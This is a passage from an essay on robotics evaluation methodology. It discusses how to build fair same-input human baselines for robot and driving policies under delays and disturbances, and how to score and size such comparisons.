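| 225 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
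| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

Including the system's own lag, the delays in the last row total roughly 395 milliseconds. The program completed only 10% of its runs at that delay, whereas the human drivers in the other study had slightly more delay even in their best condition. The comparison is not matched, because the two studies used different roads and the program aimed for 30 km/h without compensating for the delay. People could slow down and steer ahead of the bend, and in one of the degraded conditions they averaged about 23 km/h. Still, the results suggest that equal delays can have very different effects. If a matched test found a similar gap, the program's failure to allow for the delay would be a real weakness.

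Pace also includes how long the operator may look at each frame. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to mislead image-recognition networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People also made more mistakes on the altered photographs, although the changes were too small to mislead someone with time to look properly. The networks are now out of date, but the result for people still matters. An operator who takes her time over each frame may resist a disturbance that would fool her at the policy's pace.

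Two human scores are worth collecting, one in real time and one with the simulator pausing until the operator acts, because the two may differ greatly in fast tasks such as racing.

### Training the operator

A beginner's score partly measures how hard the controller is to learn. The participants at Edinburgh included young children and people who had never used a robot, and none had to reach a set standard before starting. In the first task, their average speed with the restricted view rose from 68 millimetres per second in the first run to 84 in the fifth, even though the layouts became harder, so they were evidently still learning. Varga and Haidegger argue that in many applications, skill and interface design now limit remote control more than network delay does.

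In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues at Birmingham required each participant to finish a training course three times before the test, within a time limit and without a collision. The course included the same kinds of disturbance as the test. The best performers could win a gift voucher. The researchers also varied the order of the test conditions so that practice would not favour any of them. They got usable data from 23 of the 24 participants.

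Participants had to drive a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back. The screen showed the camera picture and a map with the laser readings drawn on it. All participants got the same complete map in advance, because drivers who build up a map as they go discover different parts of the maze at different times. A policy in the same test would need that map as well.

Each participant used three kinds of control. In the first, they steered the robot themselves with a joystick. In the second, which the researchers called autonomy, they clicked on a destination and the robot planned the route and drove there. In the third, they could switch between the two at any time. Every run contained two disturbances in separate parts of the maze. Random errors in the laser's distance readings made the robot's own navigation worse, and puzzles about rotated objects distracted the driver.

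| Control | Time | Collisions | Time plus 10 s per collision | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 429.6 s | 2.43 | 453.9 s | 47.8 |
| Clicking destinations | 483.9 s | 0.61 | 490.0 s | 35.2 |
| Switching | 413.6 s | 0.57 | 419.2 s | 41.4 |

Switching gave the best combined result, presumably because drivers could hand control to the robot during the puzzles and take it back when the laser became unreliable. Most joystick collisions happened during the puzzles.

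The 36-second advantage for joystick control isn't a pure comparison between people and the robot's software, because a person also chose the destinations in the autonomous condition, and the experimenter told the participant to free the robot with the joystick if it got stuck. The laser noise didn't affect the camera picture, so joystick drivers could still see well where the robot's navigation was struggling. Every run contained both disturbances, so the totals don't show how much time the laser noise added under each kind of control. Calculating an excess drop would require clean runs and runs with one disturbance at a time.

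### What would be a fair human counterpart to a language model?

Anthropic's tests show how much the interface matters even when no person is involved. Berman and colleagues had language models move a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then replied with a seven-number command for moving the gripper. In one version, the model could also move a small red X over the gripper camera's image and ask what object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten tasks, this cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 runs) to 32% (16 of 50).

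Other aids helped the arm much less. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects had almost no effect, even though they contain similar information, perhaps because the information is spread over the whole picture. For walking robots, adding the compass heading as text helped every model. Replacing the forward view with one from behind the robot raised the score of Mythos Preview by 10.7 points but lowered that of Opus 4.6 by 3.6 points.

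Berman and colleagues also paused the simulator between the models' replies in some tests. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands per second, while the models produced one every few seconds, so without the pause they would have failed because they were too slow. The researchers did not pause the simulator for the arm, so extra thinking time can't explain the cursor's effect.

They report no human scores. A matched operator for the arm would see the same compressed images and force readings, type the same seven numbers and be free to scroll back through earlier turns. She would do some tasks with the cursor and others without it. If her score also jumped from very low to moderate with the cursor, the basic interface would be hard for anyone to use. If she did well without it, the model would be failing to use information in the pictures. But if the cursor's distances come from the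 simulator's geometry rather than from the image, the cursor is an additional sensor, and the baseline for a model that has it must be an operator who has it too.

Typing numbers is an awkward way to move a robot arm, so an operator who types might do far worse than one in a motion-capture suit. The typist's score would show how much of the model's trouble comes from the interface, while the other operator's score would give a better idea of what the arm can do with the same images.

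An exact match is hardly practical for balancing. Two seconds of balance take about 166 commands, so a person who needed five seconds for each would have to concentrate and type for 14 minutes. In another version of the test, the models wrote a short control program instead, and the best programs kept the four-legged robot upright for nearly two seconds. A programmer with the same documentation, time and number of attempts would be a more sensible baseline for that version, though this would compare engineering skill rather than steering.

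A much simpler human test would have been possible in one of the trials with the real four-legged robot. The model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was supposed to find a table, but the robot was facing a glass door that reflected the table. The model sent the robot charging towards the door, and staff had to stop it. Showing the same camera frames to a few people and asking them where the table was would have revealed whether the reflection fools people too.

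## Which disturbances should be simulated, and how do we know the task is still possible?

Fixed benchmarks often test a policy on scenes that are almost the same as its training scenes, so it can score well by repeating movements that happened to work there. LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, is a well-known example. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 95.2% of 400 attempts across all 40 tasks. That score doesn't measure whether the arm would still find a bowl that someone had moved to the other side of the table.

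Two 2025 extensions of LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, change the scenes before the robot starts. LIBERO-PRO moves the objects, rewords the instruction, or changes the starting state or the surroundings. According to *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), models that had scored over 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero under these changes, and the LIBERO-PRO team concluded that the models had memorised layouts and sequences of movements. LIBERO-Plus is broader, with 10,030 variants covering seven kinds of change at five levels of difficulty.

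### Changes in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene while the robot is working. Its 8,000 cases come from the two earlier benchmarks, and each is run twice. The first run is uninterrupted. In the second, the simulator replays the robot's recorded actions until the gripper comes within 18 cm of a chosen object, then makes one change. It moves the object or its destination, shifts the camera, changes the lighting or colours, covers part of the picture with noise and black patches, adds five irrelevant objects, or blocks the approach with an obstacle. Both runs are identical up to that moment, so the difference in success measures the effect of the change.

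All 14 policies succeeded less often, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The most successful, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. Moving the target object lowered the success rate most for 11 of the policies, while changes in lighting and colour usually mattered less. Fast-WAM was one of the exceptions, falling from 43.4% to 0.3% when noise covered the picture.

SmolVLA's success rate fell the least, by 11.0 points, but only because it started at 26.1% in the uninterrupted runs. More than half of those successes turned into failures after the change. The excess drop has the same weakness, since the success rate of a policy that already fails most of the time can't fall much further.

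Zhang and colleagues also tested three policies with the camera in its new position from the start. Each policy ran the same 1,000 cases in all three conditions.

| Policy | Original view | New view from the start | View changes mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA could do almost nothing from the new viewpoint. It did somewhat better when the camera moved mid-task, probably because it had already brought the gripper close to the object. When the researchers reduced the camera shift to a quarter of its size, X-VLA succeeded in 36.0% of cases with the new view from the start, about half its normal rate.

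Slow reactions only partly explain why robots struggle with mid-task changes. Many policies plan several movements at once and carry them out before processing a new picture, so a robot may keep reaching for a place that the object has left. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four policies received a new picture, testing 18 settings in total. The mid-task change still lowered performance by at least 11.1 points at every setting.

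### Unfamiliar roads and damaged pictures

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in the simulator CARLA. Within each pair, the road, traffic and destination are the same, but one route contains something that CARLA's standard scenes don't, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. In some of the 17 types of unfamiliar situation, such as roadworks in the next lane, the right response is to ignore the change and drive on. In *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*, Landymore quotes Geiger as saying that strong results on older benchmarks "may just be strong memorization".

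The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their original rates. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that uses the same benchmark, gives the calculation as 100 × (new rate − old rate) / old rate. SimLingo's success rate, for example, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative drop of 30.6% and a loss of 24.3 percentage points. The average loss across all seven models is about 15 percentage points, which is the figure comparable to the losses in LIBERO-MAX.

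Some of the failures suggest that the models had learned what CARLA's obstacles look like but not how to avoid obstacles in general. PlanT 2.0 gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator. It handled ordinary roadworks perfectly, but its combined score for driving and success fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the big warning sign. In another scenario, a wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road on it. The scores of all four models that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined in detail fell from nearly 100 to 0.

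Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, damaged the camera pictures instead of changing the scene. They tested Alpamayo R1, a model that predicts a car's path over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short reason for it, on 1,996 recorded clips. They applied eight kinds of damage: four strengths of random noise, two levels of artificial fog, and pictures that were too dark or too bright. With clean pictures, the predicted path was on average 2.00 metres from the recorded path. The error rose to 2.09 metres in heavy fog and 2.30 metres under the strongest noise. By comparison, a prediction that the car would continue straight ahead at the same speed was off by 6.32 metres.

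The average changed little, but individual clips changed more. Under the strongest noise, the model gave a different reason in 52.7% of clips. In one example, it switched from keeping its distance from the car ahead to driving on because nothing needed its attention. The path also differed by more than five metres from the one predicted with clean pictures in 70.6% of clips. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that this is enough to leave several lanes at highway speed, but that seems exaggerated. Their formula, as written, combines the differences at all 64 points along the path, so moving the whole path sideways by 63 centimetres would already count as five metres. The car also never drove the predicted path, so the study can't show how often it would have crashed.

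These studies found failures without having people do the disturbed tasks. Human operators can help show whether a failure was avoidable, for example whether Alpamayo's noisiest pictures still contained enough information for driving.

### Is the disturbed task still possible?

A failure counts against a policy only if the task was still possible with the policy's inputs and controls. Sometimes another policy's success shows that it was. HiMem-WAM succeeded in 68.8% of cases with the camera in its new position from the start, so if X-VLA got the same pictures, they contained enough information for a much better score than X-VLA's 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence by cleaning up noisy pictures before X-VLA received them. Their program used only the pictures, and X-VLA's success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% on 300 cases. This kind of evidence is unavailable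 when every machine fails, as at the wall with the photograph.

Many benchmarks rely on a scripted expert, a program with hand-written rules for the tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe how RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, has the expert attempt each test case first and scores the policy only on the cases where the expert succeeded. Gerstenecker and colleagues adapted a rule-based driver to their new scenarios, and it completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes. Both experts get the exact position of every object from the simulator.

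An expert like this can show that the robot's body is capable of the task. In RoboTwin, it shows that the arms can reach the object and that there is enough time. But it can't show that the sensors are good enough, because it doesn't use them. At the fork with one open corridor, an expert that is given the open corridor's location will succeed every time, even if the robot's sensor is useless. The expert's score is a lower bound on what a controller with the simulator's hidden information could achieve, and the score may be far above B(c), the best possible rate with the robot's own inputs.

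The rule-based driver can stop at the picture wall, for example, because it gets information about the wall directly from the simulator. SimLingo has only one front camera, and its picture may look very much like an open road. A person with the same view might notice the edge of the photograph, or that the painted cars don't get closer in the normal way, but she might also drive straight into the wall. We would have to test people to find out. TransFuser++ also has a laser scanner, and the laser should hit the wall whatever is printed on it. An operator who saw those readings drawn as a map would probably stop. Hitting the wall could therefore be understandable for SimLingo but a clear failure of control for TransFuser++.

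The expert is a fairer comparison for PlanT 2.0, which also gets its information from the simulator. If PlanT receives everything the expert uses, the expert's success shows that PlanT's inputs were sufficient, and no human baseline is needed.

A scripted expert's success can also hide problems with the connection between a policy and a simulator. Kim tested seven vision-language-action models on 68 industrial scenarios, and every model failed every time, though one had succeeded in 97.65% of attempts on part of LIBERO. Kim took a scripted controller's success in all 68 scenarios as evidence that the test set-up worked. But the models had to work from 256 by 256 pixel images, and a conversion program turned their outputs into joint movements. Scripted controllers usually get an object's position without a camera. If Kim's did too, its perfect score isn't evidence that the images showed the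 objects clearly or that the conversion suited the models. A human operator who used the same images and sent her commands through the same conversion would test both. If she also failed in all 68 scenarios, including the easy ones, the connection would be the first thing to check.

Automated scene checks take less work but cover less. In LIBERO-MAX, a program checks that the scene is stable and that the objects rest on something, lie within the workspace, are visible and don't collide. It rejects obvious mistakes, such as a cup floating above the table, but it doesn't attempt the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't prove that anyone could finish the task after each change, and that their human feasibility audit is still incomplete.

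A same-input operator tests the sensors, the body and the controls together. Her success is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, though her failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. For changes in the middle of a task, an experimenter could replay the policy's actions up to the change, show the operator the pictures from that part of the run, and then let her take over. If she finishes in the remaining time, the task was possible from the same position in which the policy failed. MolmoAct2 alone has 1,336 cases suitable for this test, in which it succeeded without the change and failed with it.

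### When the simulator is at fault

In one run that Zhou and colleagues examined, a policy called LingBot-VA puts a can into a basket and lets go. The can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single four-millisecond simulation step, although the robot isn't touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a program, SimuGuard, to find such cases. It records every simulation step and flags objects that move faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. It can also replay the run exactly, or with one setting changed. They traced the flying can to PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. PhysX had a badly chosen threshold for very small surfaces, so it calculated that the can and the basket wall overlapped by about two centimetres when they weren't touching. It then pushed them apart in a single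 step.

On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained this kind of error. After the researchers corrected the threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 in the original simulator. Another policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes in 300 runs. On 39 other tasks, the correction made almost no difference to LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 719 of 780 runs with it and 721 without.

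These errors were much rarer in MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO, where they affected 2 of π0.5's 400 runs, so they are unlikely to explain the large losses on the LIBERO variants. But Zhou and colleagues did not audit the variants, and inserting or moving objects during a run could create new contact problems.

The error also affected RoboTwin's filter. On the can task, the filter rejected 22 cases because the scripted expert had failed. Sixteen of those failures contained a contact error, and the expert succeeded in 13 of the 22 cases when the researchers slowed down the push that separates overlapping objects. The filter had therefore rejected cases in which the expert had done nothing wrong. An operator who only received cases that had passed the filter would never notice this, so she should also get some of the rejected ones.

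On the can task, an operator would probably discover the error quickly, because it occurred in 37 of LingBot-VA's 90 runs and makes a can that has just been put in the basket shoot across the room. She couldn't see the cause, because the error lasts for one simulation step between two camera frames, but she could report what happened. She might also learn to avoid the error by putting the can down in a different place. The human-machine gap would then be real within the simulator, but it would mostly reflect the operator's skill at working around a software bug.

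Operators would easily miss rare errors. If an error occurs in 0.5% of runs, as in the LIBERO test, someone who does 20 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Operators would also miss errors that happen before they take control. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes have objects partly inside the floor or the table. MuJoCo pushes these objects out before the robot starts to move, and the errors made little difference to π0.5's score.

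Errors that help are harder to catch because people are unlikely to complain about a lucky success. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successful runs on the five container tasks contained a contact error, and 10 of these runs failed when the researchers replayed them with the slower push. An operator could also succeed because of such an error, so a human success may not show that the task is possible. The best protection is to run a program like SimuGuard on the human runs too, and to have people review what it flags. Review is needed because fewer than a third of the flags that people checked on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, were real errors.

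### How to choose the disturbances

Zillich's stages rank disturbances by difficulty but don't specify which ones to use. A sensible start is to list what could vary in the robot's surroundings and sample widely from that list before looking at any results. For the office robot, the list might include the glass door's position, the corridor's brightness, the strength of the reflections and the handle's colour. Random combinations of these are less likely to favour people than obstacles the experimenters happened to think of, although the experimenters still decide what goes on the list.

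The next step is to look more closely at the conditions in which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Kim did this with a scripted pick-and-place controller for a Franka arm. The controller succeeded in 33.3% of the first 10,000 runs, which covered eight properties, such as the object's mass, its friction and the number of obstacles. Kim then divided the range of each continuous property into ten parts, kept those with a success rate between 30% and 70%, and did another 10,000 runs where these ranges overlapped.

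The additional runs helped a little. Kim used a statistical model to predict which runs would fail, and measured how often it gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful one. This figure rose from 75.4% to 78.0%. The second model had twice as much data, however, so the improvement may not come entirely from searching near the boundary. The runs also produced an equation for the friction at which the controller succeeds half the time. It gives a friction coefficient of 0.43 for an object of 100 grams and 0.82 for one of a kilogram. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't fit the equation.)

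If a policy fails everywhere, the experimenter has to weaken the disturbance to find the boundary between success and failure. X-VLA's success rate with the new camera view was 1.3% at full strength, 7.0% at half and 36.0% at a quarter, so the boundary must lie at a small shift. The strong disturbances should stay in the test too. A glass door that stops the policy every time is far from the policy's boundary, but if a person finds it easy, it is one of the most informative cases in the set.

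Operators should then attempt the cases the policy failed, along with a random sample of the cases it completed. Suppose a policy succeeds in 800 of 1,000 cases, and operators attempt the 200 failures and 100 of the successes. They complete 150 of the failures and 90 of the successes. On the failures alone, people succeed 75% of the time and the policy never does, a gap of 75 points. But if people would complete 90% of all 800 successes, their overall rate is (150 + 720) / 1,000, or 87%, which is only 7 points above the policy's 80%. The policy should also attempt the same cases again, because some of its failures may have been bad luck.

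People can't run as many cases as a computer can. At one minute per run, all 16,000 runs of LIBERO-MAX would take 267 hours. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version with a tenth of the cases, which they chose without regard to the policies' results. Its success rates and losses stay within 2.4 points of the full version's. The smaller version would take about 27 hours, which a small group of operators could manage in a week.

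Finally, the experimenters should set some cases aside before the search begins and use them only for the final test. Nobody should train or adjust the policy on these cases, and operators shouldn't practise on them. Gerstenecker and colleagues similarly ban training on their benchmark's routes, scenarios and new objects. The reserved cases should include at least one kind of disturbance that appears nowhere else in the test. For instance, if every earlier case involved a glass door, the final test could include a mirror.

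## How should human and machine runs be scored?

Experimenters can score these runs in two ways. A task-outcome score measures whether the robot finished, how far it got, how long it took, what it hit and whether it recovered from its mistakes. An indistinguishability score, like Zillich's second score, measures how often judges misjudge whether a human or a machine was in control. Robustness concerns outcomes, so a same-input test should rely on task-outcome scores. Judges can still help by pointing out senseless behaviour that a success rate doesn't show.

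### What counts as success?

The experimenter should define success before the first run and apply the same definition to people and software. There is no standard definition. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Success criteria appear in 98 of them, and no two are the same. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires a hold of only half a second in simulation.

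One of the surveyed methods measures the robot's error when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal and stops. Abuelsamen objects that this lets the policy determine when its own run is scored. In a same-input test, the simulator could apply a fixed rule instead, such as "within one metre of the target for three seconds". If knowing when to stop is part of the task, both the operator and the policy should have to signal that they have finished.

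### Progress, time and collisions

A yes-or-no score treats a robot that completes nine tenths of a task the same as one that never moves. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) measured how much partial credit helps. They reused runs from an earlier study that had compared two robot policies on five simulated tasks and five physical ones. Rubrics written in advance divided each task into equally weighted steps, and the researchers stopped each comparison as soon as the evidence was strong enough. With partial credit instead of yes-or-no scores, the simulated tasks took 598 runs in total rather than 1,280, and the physical tasks took 286 rather than 376.

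But partial credit can hide the failure that the test is meant to detect. An office robot that covers 90% of its route and then stops in front of the glass door would score 0.9, almost as much as one that arrives. To prevent this, the rubric should make getting past the disturbance a separate step worth a large share of the credit, and the experimenter should also report the plain success rate.

Average times are misleading if they include only successful runs, because a robot that fails all the difficult layouts will look fast. It is better to compare times on the layouts that both sides completed, or to count every failure as the full time limit.

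Combining time and collisions in one number requires a penalty per collision, and the size of that penalty can decide the result. In the maze test by Chiou and colleagues, joystick drivers were 54 seconds faster than drivers who clicked on destinations, but had 1.82 more collisions per run. With the researchers' penalty of ten seconds per collision, the joystick came out ahead. At about 30 seconds per collision, the two would have tied, and a higher penalty would have put clicking ahead. Publishing times and collisions separately lets readers choose their own penalty.

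A human score is still a lower bound on the best possible score when runs are scored by partial credit or time, but only for each measure separately. If one operator is the fastest and another has the fewest collisions, nobody has shown that a controller could achieve both.

### Recovery after an error

Recovery is the share of errors after which the robot gets back on track, and how long this takes. Comparing human and machine recovery directly can be unfair because people and software make different errors. A good policy might get stuck only in the worst corners of the building, while an operator mostly brushes against door frames.

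The replay method for mid-task changes also lets an operator take over at the moment the policy gets stuck. The policy should also take over from positions where operators got into trouble. If operators free the robot from 18 of 20 positions where the policy stays trapped, the policy's low recovery rate isn't due to unusually hard positions.

### Paired runs

In a paired test, the operator and the policy start from identical states, with the same layout, lighting and rules for when the disturbance occurs. The runs diverge once their commands differ, but neither has an easier set of starting states.

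Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a human succeeds in 90 of 100 layouts and a machine in 80. If they faced separate random layouts, the standard error of the ten-point gap (its typical error due to chance) would be 5.0 points. Now suppose they faced the same layouts, and both succeeded in 78, only the human in 12, only the machine in 2 and neither in 8. The standard error falls to 3.6 points. Matching that precision with unpaired runs would take about 1.9 times as many. Only the 14 layouts with different results help show which is better. The eight that neither completed may need a separate feasibility check.

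Each operator should see a layout only once, so the experimenter can give operators different layouts and rotate the order. The policy can repeat a layout several times to average out any randomness in its commands.

### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends mostly on the size of the gap. A common convention is to accept a 5% risk of finding a gap when there is none, and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of runs needed on each side is approximately:

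n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Success rates | Runs per side |
|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | 13 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also gives the figure of 356. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the gap narrows, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Thirteen runs each by the policy and the operator can reveal a policy whose performance collapses at a glass door, although the formula is rough for such small samples and an exact test would need a few more. Telling a good policy from a slightly better operator takes about 200 runs each.

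Readers of many robotics papers can't judge how reliable a reported rate is, because the papers omit the number of trials behind it. Only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey give that number.

The excess drop takes more runs to measure because it combines four success rates. It was only two points in the invented fogged-camera example, but with 20 runs for each rate, the margin of error would be about 28 points either way. Reducing that margin to ten points would take about 160 runs for each rate, or 640 in total.

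Experimenters can save runs by stopping early, but if they check an ordinary significance test after every run and stop at the first favourable result, they will find false differences more than 5% of the time. Snyder and colleagues instead use a running product that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, they multiply it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the two scores and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose before seeing the new result. If the side with score r₁ is really no better, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so they can stop when it does. With ξ at 0.5 and a steady difference of 0.4, the product grows by a factor of 1.2 with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

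### Several runs by the same operator

All these calculations assume independent runs, but two runs by the same person tend to be alike. An operator who handles the joystick badly will probably do so in all 20 of her runs. With k operators who each do m runs, the data are worth about as much as this number of independent runs:

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs by the same operator. If ρ is 0.1, 200 runs by 10 operators are equivalent to 69 independent runs, while 200 runs by 40 operators are equivalent to 143. More runs by the same 10 operators help less and less, and can never bring the equivalent number of independent runs above 100. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six operators made 120 attempts at each task, which would be equivalent to about 41 independent attempts if ρ were 0.1.

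This matters for claims about people in general, but less for the bound on what the robot's inputs allow, which needs only one operator's true success rate. Two hundred runs by one skilled person can estimate that rate well if she isn't still learning during the test.

Likewise, many runs of one trained policy measure only that policy's performance, but a claim about the training method requires several separately trained policies. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can also be correlated because they share a set-up or follow one another in continuous operation.

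Snyder and colleagues' early-stopping method also requires independent runs. Because it accepts any score between 0 and 1, an experimenter could use each operator's average as one observation and compare it with the policy's average on the same layouts. The experimenter would then need more operators, but would avoid treating repeated runs by one person as independent evidence.

### Average, trained or best operator?

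Suppose a policy gets past the glass door in 80% of runs, while members of the public average 70%, trained operators average 85%, and the best operator manages 95%. The policy is ten percentage points better than the public, five worse than trained operators, and 15 worse than the best operator. Which comparison is useful depends on the question. A company deciding whether to hire remote drivers should compare the policy with trained operators, while an engineer who wants to know how much better the software could be should compare it with the best operator.

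The best operator's score is partly luck, so it tends to overstate her skill. If ten operators each have an 85% chance of succeeding on any run, and each does 20 runs, the highest score among them will average about 96%. Picking the best operator from one set of runs and measuring her success rate on a new set removes this bias.

Readers can't tell which baseline was used unless the experimenters describe the people and the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists details that would also suit robot tests. They include the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had during the test and any differences from the AI's test. If the human score isn't an average or the same measure as the model's, experimenters must justify the choice. That rule would apply to "best operator"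 scores. Reports on robot tests should also give the display, the control device, the delay and the number of practice runs.

### Can judges tell who is in control?

*AI or Human?*, a study with a two-armed robot in Barcelona, illustrates why indistinguishability is harder to interpret. Each of the 34 participants had four short interactions with the robot. In one task, it answered questions about a fictional university building. In the other, the participant had a small package and decided during the conversation whether to hand it to the robot. The robot did each task once standing still and once moving around. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the robot's replies for half of the participants, and one of two human operators typed them for the other half. The researchers delayed the model's replies to imitate typing.

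After each interaction, the participants said whether they thought a person or an AI was in control. They were right in 71 of 136 cases, or 52.2%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

| Actually in control | Judged to be AI | Judged to be human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 53 | 15 |
| Person | 50 | 18 |

The judges called the robot an AI about three quarters of the time, whether the model or a human operator controlled it. The model therefore didn't convince people that it was human, but neither did the operators, possibly because they had to follow guidelines and sounded formal. The 136 answers also aren't independent, since each participant gave four and only two operators produced all the human replies.

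The study also provides little evidence about steering, because the language model and the operators triggered the same movement software. Any weakness in the robot's navigation would have affected both, so the judges were mainly comparing conversations.

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* compared human and machine movement in a video game. Sixty judges watched pairs of videos, some showing a human player and a software agent heading for the same goal, and chose which was more likely to be human. The researchers cut the end of the human videos, where players stood still before stopping the recording, because the pause would have revealed that they were human. The judges were right 84% of the time with one agent and 77% with the other, although both agents reliably reached the goal.

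The players and the software received different inputs. The players saw the full picture and a small map, while both software agents received the direction and distance of the goal, and one also received a coarse depth image. When judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the one with the depth image more human-like, yet judges also told that agent apart from real players more easily. Different groups of judges faced the two agents, which may explain the contradiction, but the results still show that such rankings can be unstable.

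### Does seeming human make a robot robust?

A robot can get a poor indistinguishability score because it performs better than people. If it passes every obstacle at a perfectly steady speed, judges may recognise it each time. In the fogged-camera example, however, the robot and the operator might be indistinguishable because they hit the same walls, even though neither copes with the fog.

Programmers can also make a machine seem human by limiting it on purpose. In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009), Hingston proposed a test for software players, or bots, which became the BotPrize competition. People and bots fought each other in a shooting game and used a special gun to tag opponents as human or bot. In 2012, two bots were judged human more than half the time. According to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012),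 the programmers of one winner, UT², made its aim worse when it moved quickly or shot from far away. They also made it chase particular enemies even when this wasn't in its interest, because people hold grudges. The other winner, *MirrorBot*, used mirroring behaviour inspired by people.

The winning bots at BotPrize 2012, MirrorBot and UT², got human ratings of about 52%, while the real people averaged only 40%. One of UT²'s creators said the result was no fluke, but it rested on very few judgements. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, reports 52.2% from 23 judgements for MirrorBot and 51.9% from 27 for UT², or 12 and 14 human tags. With one fewer human tag each, both bots would have fallen below 50%.

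Copying people can improve a bot's performance as well as its appearance. UT² also replayed recorded human routes when it was stuck or exploring, and Schrum and colleagues found that it got stuck less often as a result. A task-outcome score would show this improvement without judges.

A later experiment with the navigation game gives the clearest evidence that one kind of score can change while the other stays about the same. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) retrained the agent with the depth image. They penalised it for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly, and let it turn by smaller angles. The typical judge had picked out the human in five of six pairs with the old agent, but did so in only three of six with the new one, no better than guessing. Both agents took about the same time to reach the goal. Fewer collisions might make an agent more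 robust, but smooth camera movements probably wouldn't, and the judges' score doesn't separate the two.

Milani and colleagues let an agent pass if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. This rule makes it easier for an agent to pass in a small study, because fewer judges produce a wider interval. They checked that their agent still passed with random samples of 50 judges instead of 92. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below a limit set in advance, such as 60%.

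### What judges notice

Defenders of human judges can reply that a success rate doesn't show how a robot fails. Two robots might each fail in 20% of runs, one because reflections hide the side passage and the other because it keeps driving into a plain wall. A judge would notice the difference at once. Zillich made a similar point about robots that stay trapped beside an obvious way out.

This is a good reason to have people watch the runs, but they can describe what went wrong instead of guessing who is in control. Milani and colleagues asked their judges to explain their choices and sorted 395 explanations into categories. Some concerned style, such as smooth movement, but others would matter for robustness, such as running in circles, hitting objects or heading purposefully towards the goal.

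A rubric could turn such remarks into counts. For the office robot, it might look like this:

| Behaviour to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | Drives at the glass door five times from the same angle |
| Missing a way out | Stays put for 30 seconds although the side passage is in view |
| Ignoring feedback | Keeps its wheels turning while the camera picture stays the same |
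| Losing the goal | Turns round and returns to the starting room |
| Stopping too early | Signals that it has arrived while still in the corridor |

For each event, the raters would also note when it began, whether the robot recovered and how long that took. They should watch the robot's camera footage and sensor readings, because a way out that is obvious from overhead may be invisible to the robot. They also shouldn't know whether a person or a machine is in control, because they may call the same pause thoughtful in a person and senseless in a machine.

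Two raters should score some of the runs separately to check that the categories are clear. Milani and colleagues did this with a quarter of their explanations and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their average kappa was 0.78.

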